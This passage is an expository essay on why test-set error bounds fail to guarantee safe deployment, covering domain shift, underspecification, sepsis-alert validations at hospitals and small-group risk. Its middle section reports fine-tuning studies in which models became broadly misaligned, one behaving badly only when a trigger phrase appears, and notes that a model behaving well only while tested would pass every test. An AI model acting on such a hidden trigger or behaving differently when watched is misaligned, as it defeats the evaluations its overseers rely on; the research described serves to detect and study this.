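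An evaluator can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. A difference of 10 points means that the best classifier of the relevant kind is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But finding the best classifier is computationally intractable even for linear models. Using one that is less accurate will tend to underestimate the divergence, but a valid bound needs an overestimate.

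Ben-David and colleagues tried the approach on Amazon product reviews, using linear models to classify reviews as positive or negative from 1,600 common words and phrases. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. At that sample size, the theorem's allowance for finite samples is about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million unlabelled reviews of each type. They left it out, and even then the divergence between clothing reviews and reviews of books or DVDs was well above 1/2. This makes the result useless as a guarantee, and they didn't offer it as one. But they found that models trained on product types with a higher estimated divergence from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. An evaluator might reasonably use such an estimate as a warning sign.

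### The term that needs labels

More data of the same kind would shrink the sampling allowance but not the third term, which includes the best joint model's error on target cases. Nobody can measure that error without knowing the right answers for some of those cases. As Ben-David and colleagues note, anyone with enough target labels to measure it accurately would not need to adapt a source model. For the product reviews, they relied on a sensible judgement about English to treat the term as negligible, arguing that one good classifier probably exists for all products because words of praise are much the same for a novel and a deep fryer. Of the 24 bounds that Redko and colleagues listed, 16 contain a term that cannot be estimated from the data the method assumes.

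One of their examples, adapted here to triage, shows what can happen when the third term is ignored. There are two clinics, and the model can only choose a cut-off temperature. Thermometers at the first clinic give only readings that end in an even digit, and those at the second give only readings that end in an odd digit. Each clinic has 100 possible readings, all equally common. Every patient at the first clinic is routine, and every patient at the second is urgent.

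Two cut-offs disagree about the readings between them, and any such range contains almost equal numbers of even and odd readings. The divergence is therefore at most 1 percentage point. A model that calls every patient routine makes no errors at the first clinic and is wrong about every patient at the second. No cut-off works at both clinics, so the third term is about 1 and the theorem still holds. But an evaluator with labels from the first clinic and only temperatures from the second would see a perfect test result and almost no divergence.

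The clinics also satisfy covariate shift, a common assumption under which the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings. They satisfy it trivially, because no reading occurs at both clinics.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that the difficulty extends beyond any single bound or method. They consider three assumptions: the inputs in the two settings are similar, one model does well in both, and covariate shift holds. If either of the first two fails, the other assumptions cannot guarantee success for any method without target labels. In Redko and colleagues' version of the result, for any method and any amount of data, there is a labelling of the target inputs for which the method has at least a one-half probability of returning a model that is wrong at least half the time. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness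 of Domain Adaptation*, add that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of the data can be unlabelled target inputs.

Reweighting does not solve this problem. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model must answer "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. In the source data, the right answer is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" everywhere else. The best cut-off is 0.7, which gets only the inputs above 0.9 wrong. Suppose also that every deployment input is above 0.9. Reweighting then ignores everything below 0.9 and moves the cut-off to 1. If the right answer above 0.9 is still "yes", reweighting turns a model that is always wrong in deployment into one that is always right. If the right answer there has become "no", it does the reverse. The labelled source data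 and the unlabelled deployment inputs are identical in both cases, so the developer cannot work out from them whether to reweight.

### A few hundred new labels

The impossibility results apply only to methods that have no target labels. An evaluator who has some can apply the ordinary test-set bound to the new distribution. Suppose she draws 300 cases at random from the setting where 10% are urgent and has physicians label them. Model A would make about 3 errors, which gives an upper bound of 2.6% at 95% confidence. Model B would make about 16, which gives a bound of about 8%. Both bounds are lower than the 12% she could carry over from 10,000 old cases, and they require no assumption about how the two settings are related. The sample would also make model B's weakness hard to overlook, because it would include about 30 urgent cases and model B would miss about 15 of them.

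Target labels can also replace source data in training. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much weight their bound gives to each kind of data. With numbers close to those for the product reviews, once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, it is best to ignore the source data, even if there is an infinite amount of it. With fewer target examples, a mixture can be better.

The effort of labelling 300 cases is small compared with the harm of deploying a bad triage model, so it is surprising how much theoretical work has gone into avoiding it. In some settings, though, labels are unavailable because the clinic hasn't opened yet or the right answer emerges only years later. Like the old bound, the new one covers only the distribution that supplied its sample, so if the mix of cases changes again, the evaluator needs another sample. For inputs that no sample has covered, she has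 to rely on the model to generalise correctly.

### Models that tie on the test

A test score is often weak evidence of how a model will extend what it learned, because many different models can get the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on data from outside that distribution.

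"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" gives its simplest example using an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average time D for which people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only this difference from the case counts, not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.5 and D = 2.5. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 2% in the second. The forecast depends on the values from which the fitting procedure starts.

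D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training the same model many times, changing only details that should not matter, usually the random seed that sets the initial weights. They checked that the models did about equally well on ordinary held-out data, then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a behaviour that deployment requires. A wider spread between the models on the stress tests than on the held-out data is the sign of underspecification, since the shift itself could make all of them worse together.

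The table gives results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of a larger network that had first been trained on 300 million images. The copies of the larger network differed both in the seed and in how their final training stage was initialised. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places. Standard deviations are in brackets, in percentage points.

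| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | Larger network: mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between 50 copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict how well it would do on the corrupted ones. But differences due to the seed were small compared with the overall loss of accuracy. All 50 copies fell from about 76% to around 20% on pixelated images, so even the best copy was a bad classifier for them.

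The language results show underspecification more clearly. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times from scratch, and fine-tuned each version 20 times for several tasks. On a task that involved working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The stress test used sentences whose wording settled the answer, and measured how far each model relied instead on the gender balance of occupations, for example by being less likely to link "she" to a mechanic. The correlation between a model's gender associations and real employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on this task, and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a second task, scoring how similar two sentences are. Accuracy was only weakly related to this reliance on stereotypes, so a developer could have chosen a model that relied on them less, with little or no loss of accuracy, but only by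 testing for it.

The medical evidence is mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. For ten copies of a skin-condition classifier, the variation within most skin types was no larger than chance would produce, and the one exception was weak. Fifteen models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records scored similarly on the standard test but diverged when the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests unrelated to the diagnosis. These models used three network designs as well as different seeds, so the seed can't explain all of the spread. But when two models differed only in their seed, the altered records mostly changed one model's decisions for different patients and times than the other's.

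When every accurate model shares a failure, the cause and the remedy differ from those of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any model that made the best use of those data would rely on it, and training more copies wouldn't help. The developer has to change the data, whereas with underspecification an acceptable model may already be among the candidates.

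A bound on average error can't help a developer choose among the tied models, because it certifies them all alike. Robustness guarantees can help, but only for the changes they cover. Zhao notes that such a guarantee may depend on a threat model, a specified set of changes that an attacker could make to an input, and that natural shifts may fall outside this set. Stress tests have the same limitation, and each result applies to only one trained model. D'Amour and colleagues warn against treating a single result as a fact about an architecture or a training method, which implies that developers have to repeat the tests after retraining a model.

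### Narrow training with broad effects

These experiments are from 2020, and the models in them are small by current standards. Later work on modern language models has shown a more dramatic effect, in which training on a narrow task changes behaviour on subjects that the training data did not cover.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't disclose them. They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of the answers were what the researchers call misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, so the 20% does not describe ordinary use. But even a very tight test-set bound on how well the model had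 learned its training task would not have revealed the change.

One of their controls is relevant to underspecification. They trained other models on the same insecure code, but in these examples the users asked for it, saying it was for a computer security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. Two models can therefore both learn to write insecure code and still behave differently on other tasks, depending on what the training examples implied about why the code was insecure.

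In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting models gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and looked normal otherwise. Testing without the trigger, with any number of questions, would have given a reassuring result and a valid bound on the rate of misaligned answers to such questions. In deployment, one user who knew the phrase would be enough to violate premise 2.

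Later experiments produced the effect with other data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and found broad misalignment even in a model with half a billion parameters. Harmless data can also change a model's behaviour outside its training task. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment, so the change isn't deep or permanent. But someone must first detect it by testing the model on subjects outside its training task.

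The copies in the seed experiments diverged unpredictably, whereas fine-tuning on insecure code pushed models in a recognisable direction. That gives some hope for a theory of how training generalises, but so far researchers have mostly found the direction by running the experiment.

### Whether simplicity settles the matter

How alarming this is depends on how much freedom training leaves in a system's behaviour on new inputs. As far as logic alone is concerned, it leaves a great deal. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the possibilities in a small example. A function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. The data show that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these data, and exactly one in 19 of them gives any particular answer for the input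 0. The obvious guess, a function that returns its input, gives 0, while the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits the data just as well and gives 9.

The same reasoning applies to safety. If condition E held in every test, the rules "behave well" and "behave well while E holds" agree on all the evidence. E could be the absence of a trigger phrase, as it was for Betley and colleagues, or a sign that the model is being tested. No bound computed from those tests can distinguish the two rules, because they have the same empirical risk and the same population risk on the test distribution.

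In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between test and deployment calls for a new kind of alignment research. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers differently, and they argue that these internal differences determine how the networks behave in new contexts. Testing and evaluation alone therefore can't provide assurance for a general-purpose system that people use everywhere, and developers need to understand how training data shape a model's internal computation.

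The natural reply is that training doesn't pick at random from all the rules that fit the data. Wilson argued in 2025 that deep networks combine great flexibility with a soft preference for simple solutions, and that this preference explains much of their success on new data. A model that returned 9 for the input 0 would have had to learn a strange cubic for no reason. "Behave well while E holds" looks similarly contrived, because it is the simpler rule plus an exception that no training example required. If training favours short descriptions, most of the alarming possibilities are unlikely enough for a developer to reasonably ignore.

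This reply has considerable merit, since no model would generalise without some such preference. Ebtekar and colleagues go further and treat a preference for short programs as the ideal form of learning, which they think leading AI systems roughly approximate. But they also show why calling a function "simple" isn't enough to settle the argument. The strange cubic and the obvious answer belong to different families of 361 functions each, so a bound based on family size would penalise them equally. A preference for one over the other has to come from outside the data.

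Simplicity may also favour the wrong solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can represent the same function. With n training examples, each solution gets a score of approximately

n × (average loss) + c × ln n

where c measures the solution's complexity, and Bayesian learning favours the lower score. Suppose the intended solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than a crude alternative, but its complexity is higher by 100. The crude solution then has the better score until n reaches about 117,000. After that the data win, because the first term grows faster than the second.

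If the two solutions have the same loss on the training distribution and differ only outside it, the first terms cancel, and the simpler solution is preferred however much data of the same kind is added. Whether this is good depends on which solution is simpler. It probably is good when the choice is between "behave well" and "behave well while E holds". Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that it isn't when the intended behaviour is a complicated set of human values and the alternative is a crude imitation that gets the same training score. Their argument concerns ideal Bayesian learning, and they acknowledge that ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the solutions that Bayesian learning would prefer.

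Experiments on fine-tuning give the worry some support. Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad advice about medicine but behave normally otherwise, and succeeded only when they added a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became harmful in general, and this general solution fitted the training data better for a given amount of change to the weights. In that sense "give harmful answers" was simpler than "give harmful answers about medicine", so a preference for simplicity helped make the model harmful on other subjects too. A developer who fine-tunes a triage model on one hospital's slightly careless notes would have similar reason to check what else the model has learned from them.

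## When measured error is not harm: sepsis prediction in hospitals

Premise 3 requires the loss to measure the harm. Hospitals have tested this, mostly unintentionally, with models that predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want a warning before doctors would otherwise notice. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

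### Ranking patients and alerting staff

Most studies of these models report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. In the terms of the first section, 1 − AUROC is the average 0-or-1 loss over such pairs of patients, where the loss is 1 if the model ranks the pair wrongly.

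A ranking has no threshold, but an alert needs one. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whose score reaches the threshold, and specificity is the share of other patients whose score stays below it. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who do have or develop sepsis. If p is the share of all patients who develop it, then

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

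Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. In a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it correctly flags 60 of them and wrongly flags 90 others, so its PPV is 40%. If only 10 of the 1,000 develop sepsis, it flags 6 correctly and 99 wrongly, and its PPV is below 6%. The AUROC can be the same in both wards, but staff in the second must handle more than 16 false alerts for every true one.

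### Version 1 at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's first model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, about 7%. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis (67%) and still produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

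Chance can't explain the lower AUROC, because its 95% confidence interval was 0.62 to 0.64. Much of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the US health agencies, which relies more on clinical signs. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

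Epic replied that the researchers had picked a threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that each health system has to balance missed cases against false alerts for each type of user. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the AUROC, which is the same at every threshold. At a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than 67% of cases.

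A later study at the same hospital shows how much these measures depend on timing. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the same measures three times for 77,582 hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time using the patient's highest score up to a different cut-off time.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
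|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors use to look for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Before any of these orders, the positive predictive value (PPV) was about 4.9%, the share of patients who developed sepsis, so an alert was no better than picking patients at random.

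Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model depended on clinicians' own judgement that a patient might have sepsis, since antibiotics were among its inputs. But part of the drop occurred because less information is available early in a hospital stay. A simple comparison model that used no orders from clinicians also got worse, but only from 0.60 to 0.51.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Unlike the first, Epic's second model uses an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own patients. Its main test so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 encounters (emergency department visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems after each had introduced the model. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more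 than 100 health care organisations still used version 1.

For each site, the researchers found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The table gives the results and the share of encounters flagged at each threshold, which follows from the other figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
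| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters flagged | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Alerts to evaluate per case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

Version 2 did well at new hospitals by the usual measure, AUROC. Its results at the four sites were about as good as or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's internal tests. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, scored only 0.65 to 0.84. The problem with timing also shrank. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

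Alerts would create more work at Michigan, which would have to flag almost four times as large a share of encounters as MetroHealth to catch the same 60% of cases. AUROC is also a poor guide to the share of flagged patients who have sepsis (the PPV). MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

A hospital also cannot choose its alert threshold from the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own threshold of 14, it would have received fewer alerts and caught fewer than 60% of cases, but its AUROC would have been the same.

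Michigan's 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count wasn't yet available, and it excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. The excluded patients were 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If we count them as missed, since the model had no usable score for them, Michigan's sensitivity falls to about 42%.

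In the last two rows of the table, each score counts as a separate prediction of whether sepsis will follow within four hours. This reflects the experience of staff who respond to alerts as they arrive more closely than counting each patient once does. Wong and colleagues tried silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low.

Muting may also hide useful alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, where it ran without showing alerts to staff. They found an AUROC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospitalisation once, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one when they counted predictions hour by hour.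 With an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUROC was 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert often mutes a later one that would have come close to the onset of sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.86 and 0.62 partly to the usual way of selecting scores. For a patient with sepsis, the usual method took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discarded earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it took the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays were short (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so there was little time for a false alert. The 0.62 is still much lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found for predictions over four hours. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Boston hospitals used the model without local fine-tuning and Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately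 for each hour after admission.

### A label that stands in for sepsis

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. No blood test can confirm whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to build a label from hospital records for every study. Version 2 learned to predict Sepsis-3, a research definition that combines signs of infection and organ failure.

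Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared three such labels on the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They had trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 of the group's earlier encounters, and clinicians did not see its predictions during the test.

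| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model and the patients are the same in every row, so a vendor could quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85, and both would be right. The model scored higher on SEP-1 than on the definition it was trained to predict. However, its alerts were more often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition.

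The choice of patients matters even more than the label. More than two thirds of the encounters were visits to the emergency department that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. So about 70% of the pairs behind the 0.89 compare a patient who had sepsis with someone who was well enough to leave. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. A threshold that balanced the two kinds of error in this group would have flagged 36% of them, and about one in five of those flagged had sepsis. These are the patients for whom a doctor might actually want help, since few people need a computer to tell them that a patient with a sprained ankle is unlikely to have sepsis. (The next section deals with averages that hide differences between groups.)

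The Sepsis-3 label depends partly on what clinicians did. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If staff missed a case of sepsis and never treated it, the patient was recorded as not having sepsis. An alert for that patient would count as a false alarm, even though it is the kind of alert a hospital would most want.

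The label can also come too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started them 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Version 2's median alert came 1.9 hours before that point in the cases it caught at Emory. The patients were different, and reading a written case is easier than working on a busy ward, so we can't simply subtract one number from the other. But a model can predict Sepsis-3 perfectly and still prompt treatment hours after many doctors would have started it.

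### Putting the costs back

Even with a perfect label, a missed case and a false alert do different amounts of harm, as in the triage example. Version 1's record at Michigan shows the effect of counting them equally. It made 1,709 misses and about 6,130 false alerts, an error rate of 20%. A model that never raised an alert would have missed all 2,552 cases but had an error rate of under 7%. The 0-or-1 loss therefore ranks never alerting above using the software, and even a very tight bound on the error rate would not correct that ranking.

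Decision-curve analysis, a method from 2006, replaces equal costs with stated ones. It starts with a judgement about t, the probability of sepsis at which a clinician would be indifferent between acting and not acting. If she would accept ten unnecessary checks to find one case, then t is 1/11. With TP for the number of patients flagged correctly, FP for the number flagged wrongly and n for the number of patients,

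net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

When t is 1/11, the factor t/(1 − t) is 0.1, so ten false alerts cancel out the benefit of finding one case. If a missed case counts as a harm of 1 and a false alert as a harm of t/(1 − t), the expected harm H from the first section equals the share of patients with sepsis minus the net benefit. So for a given group of patients, the option with the highest net benefit has the lowest expected harm.

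A decision curve plots net benefit against t and compares the model with acting on everybody and acting on nobody. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference", which makes clear that the horizontal position is a choice about values. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and recommends reporting a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, alongside the AUROC.

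Given its results at Michigan with an alert threshold of 6, version 1 was better than both having no alerts and checking every patient only for hospitals that considered finding one case worth between about 7 and 17 false alerts. If a hospital valued a case at less than that, having no alerts was better. If it valued a case at more, checking every patient was better, because this would find the other 1,709 cases with about 29,800 more unnecessary checks.

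The next table shows the same calculation for version 2, with approximate figures per 10,000 encounters at the 60% thresholds. Having no alerts gives a net benefit of 0, and checking everyone gives a negative net benefit at all four sites for both exchange rates.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 246 | 384 | 210 | 108 |
| False alerts | 1,650 | 1,090 | 630 | 430 |
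| Net benefit if a case is worth 10 false alerts | 81 | 275 | 147 | 65 |
| Net benefit if a case is worth 5 false alerts | −84 | 166 | 84 | 22 |

MetroHealth has the highest AUROC but, at ten false alerts per case, the lowest net benefit, because it has so few sepsis cases to find. At Michigan, the exchange rate determines whether the alerts are worth having. The table keeps each threshold fixed, but a hospital that dislikes false alerts could choose a higher threshold and avoid the negative result. Dutta and colleagues calculated full decision curves at Mass General Brigham and found that the model gave a net benefit only at low values of t, which represent people who don't much mind false alerts.

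Decision curves also have limits. They give every detected case the same value, whether the patient is about to go into shock or would have recovered anyway. The usual calculation counts each patient once, so it leaves out the burden of the repeated alerts in the four-hour figures. It also relies on the same sepsis label, so an alert for a case the label missed still counts as false.

### What happens after an alert

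An alert helps a patient only if it leads staff to do something useful. In the 2021 study, version 1 correctly flagged 843 patients, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. Epic defended the model by citing these 183 as patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers pointed out that the 183 were only 7% of the patients with sepsis. If only these patients benefit, the hospital has to deal with about 37 other alerts for each useful one, and the break-even point in the decision analysis moves from 7 to 37. That may be too pessimistic, since a timely alert could also have improved the care of some of the other 660.

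Staff who receive many false alerts may start to ignore true ones too. If they act on only half of all alerts, chosen roughly at random, a model with 60% sensitivity helps no more patients than one with 30% sensitivity whose alerts are all acted on. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might be a reasonable compromise between alert fatigue and better decisions. If that were the break-even point in a decision curve, one false alert would do as much harm as finding one and a half cases does good. This is absurd if a false alert only takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but it makes more sense if each one also makes staff less likely to respond to the next true alert. The validation studies didn't measure how often staff ignored alerts, so nobody can calculate this harm from their data.

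Doctors' responses to an alert can also change whether a patient is labelled as having sepsis. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient's organs never begin to fail, the patient doesn't meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert that prevented it counts as false. If an alert instead prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, those orders help the patient meet the definition, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect may have inflated their results, because staff could see version 2's alerts during the study. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, which is some reassurance, although staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1.

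In other settings the feedback can be worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) considers prediction models that cause harm while remaining accurate. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, some who could have lived will die, and their deaths will make the model look accurate.

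None of these validation studies of Epic's models measured whether the alerts helped or harmed patients. In Boston and at Mass General Brigham, staff never saw the alerts. Wong and colleagues say that their 2026 study was not designed to assess effects on outcomes such as mortality. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that links the Epic model to better outcomes. In that study, Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and found that the odds of death from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve.

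Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes one with 598 emergency patients in which a warning flag and a message to the pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 for the others. According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, the difference in hospital mortality was not statistically significant, though a trial of that size could easily miss a real effect. In another randomised study, included in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, an alert for septic shock made almost no difference to the rate of early treatment (39.0% and 38.9%). In a Thai trial covered by the systematic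 review, the model had an AUROC of 0.93. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, and the median wait fell from 50 minutes to 46.

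## Groups and situations hidden by an average

Even when the loss measures harm perfectly, an evaluator learns only its average, and premise 4 holds only if that average is what matters. The sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, for example, ranked patients well overall but much less well among those admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that owes adequate care to every kind of patient also needs to know the group risk, which is the expected loss within one part of the population.

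If every input belongs to exactly one of K groups, and group g makes up a share p_g of the inputs and has group risk R_g, then

R = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + p_K R_K

No term in this sum is negative, so R_g is at most R/p_g. If a group makes up 1% of inputs, the system can be wrong on every one of them while its average error stays at 1%. The upper bound of 1.2% from the 10,000-case triage test allows an error rate of up to 2.4% in a group that makes up 50% of patients, up to 24% in a group that makes up 5%, and up to 100% in any group that makes up less than 1.2%.

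### How many cases a group guarantee takes

An evaluator can get a guarantee for one group by applying the test-set bound to that group's cases alone. A 10,000-case triage test includes about 100 urgent cases. Model A would typically miss one of them, which gives an exact binomial bound of about 4.7% on its miss rate at 95% confidence. Even with no misses, the bound would be about 3%. Model B would miss about 50 and get a bound of about 59%, so the two models have very different bounds for urgent patients despite having the same overall bound. But even model A's guarantee is weaker for this group, with a bound about four times as high as its overall bound of 1.2%.

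Showing with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of urgent cases takes 299 urgent cases without a single miss. Finding that many urgent cases would take roughly 30,000 cases drawn at random from all patients, so it is much easier to draw the 299 at random from patients the hospital already knows were urgent. A model that misses 1% of urgent cases would pass this test only about one time in 20, so in practice the evaluator needs either a better model or more cases.

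Small groups also make it hard to show that two groups are treated equally. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant effect of race. The tool's advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the data were compatible with a rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients.

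An evaluator who reports bounds for many groups also has to divide δ among them, as with a list of candidate models. With 20 groups, the bound for 100 cases without a miss rises from 3.0% to 5.8%, and with 1,000 groups it rises to 9.4%. Splitting the same data into smaller groups raises the bounds more. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so a test of 10,000 cases has about ten cases for each. With δ divided among all the combinations, ten cases without an error give a bound of 63%.

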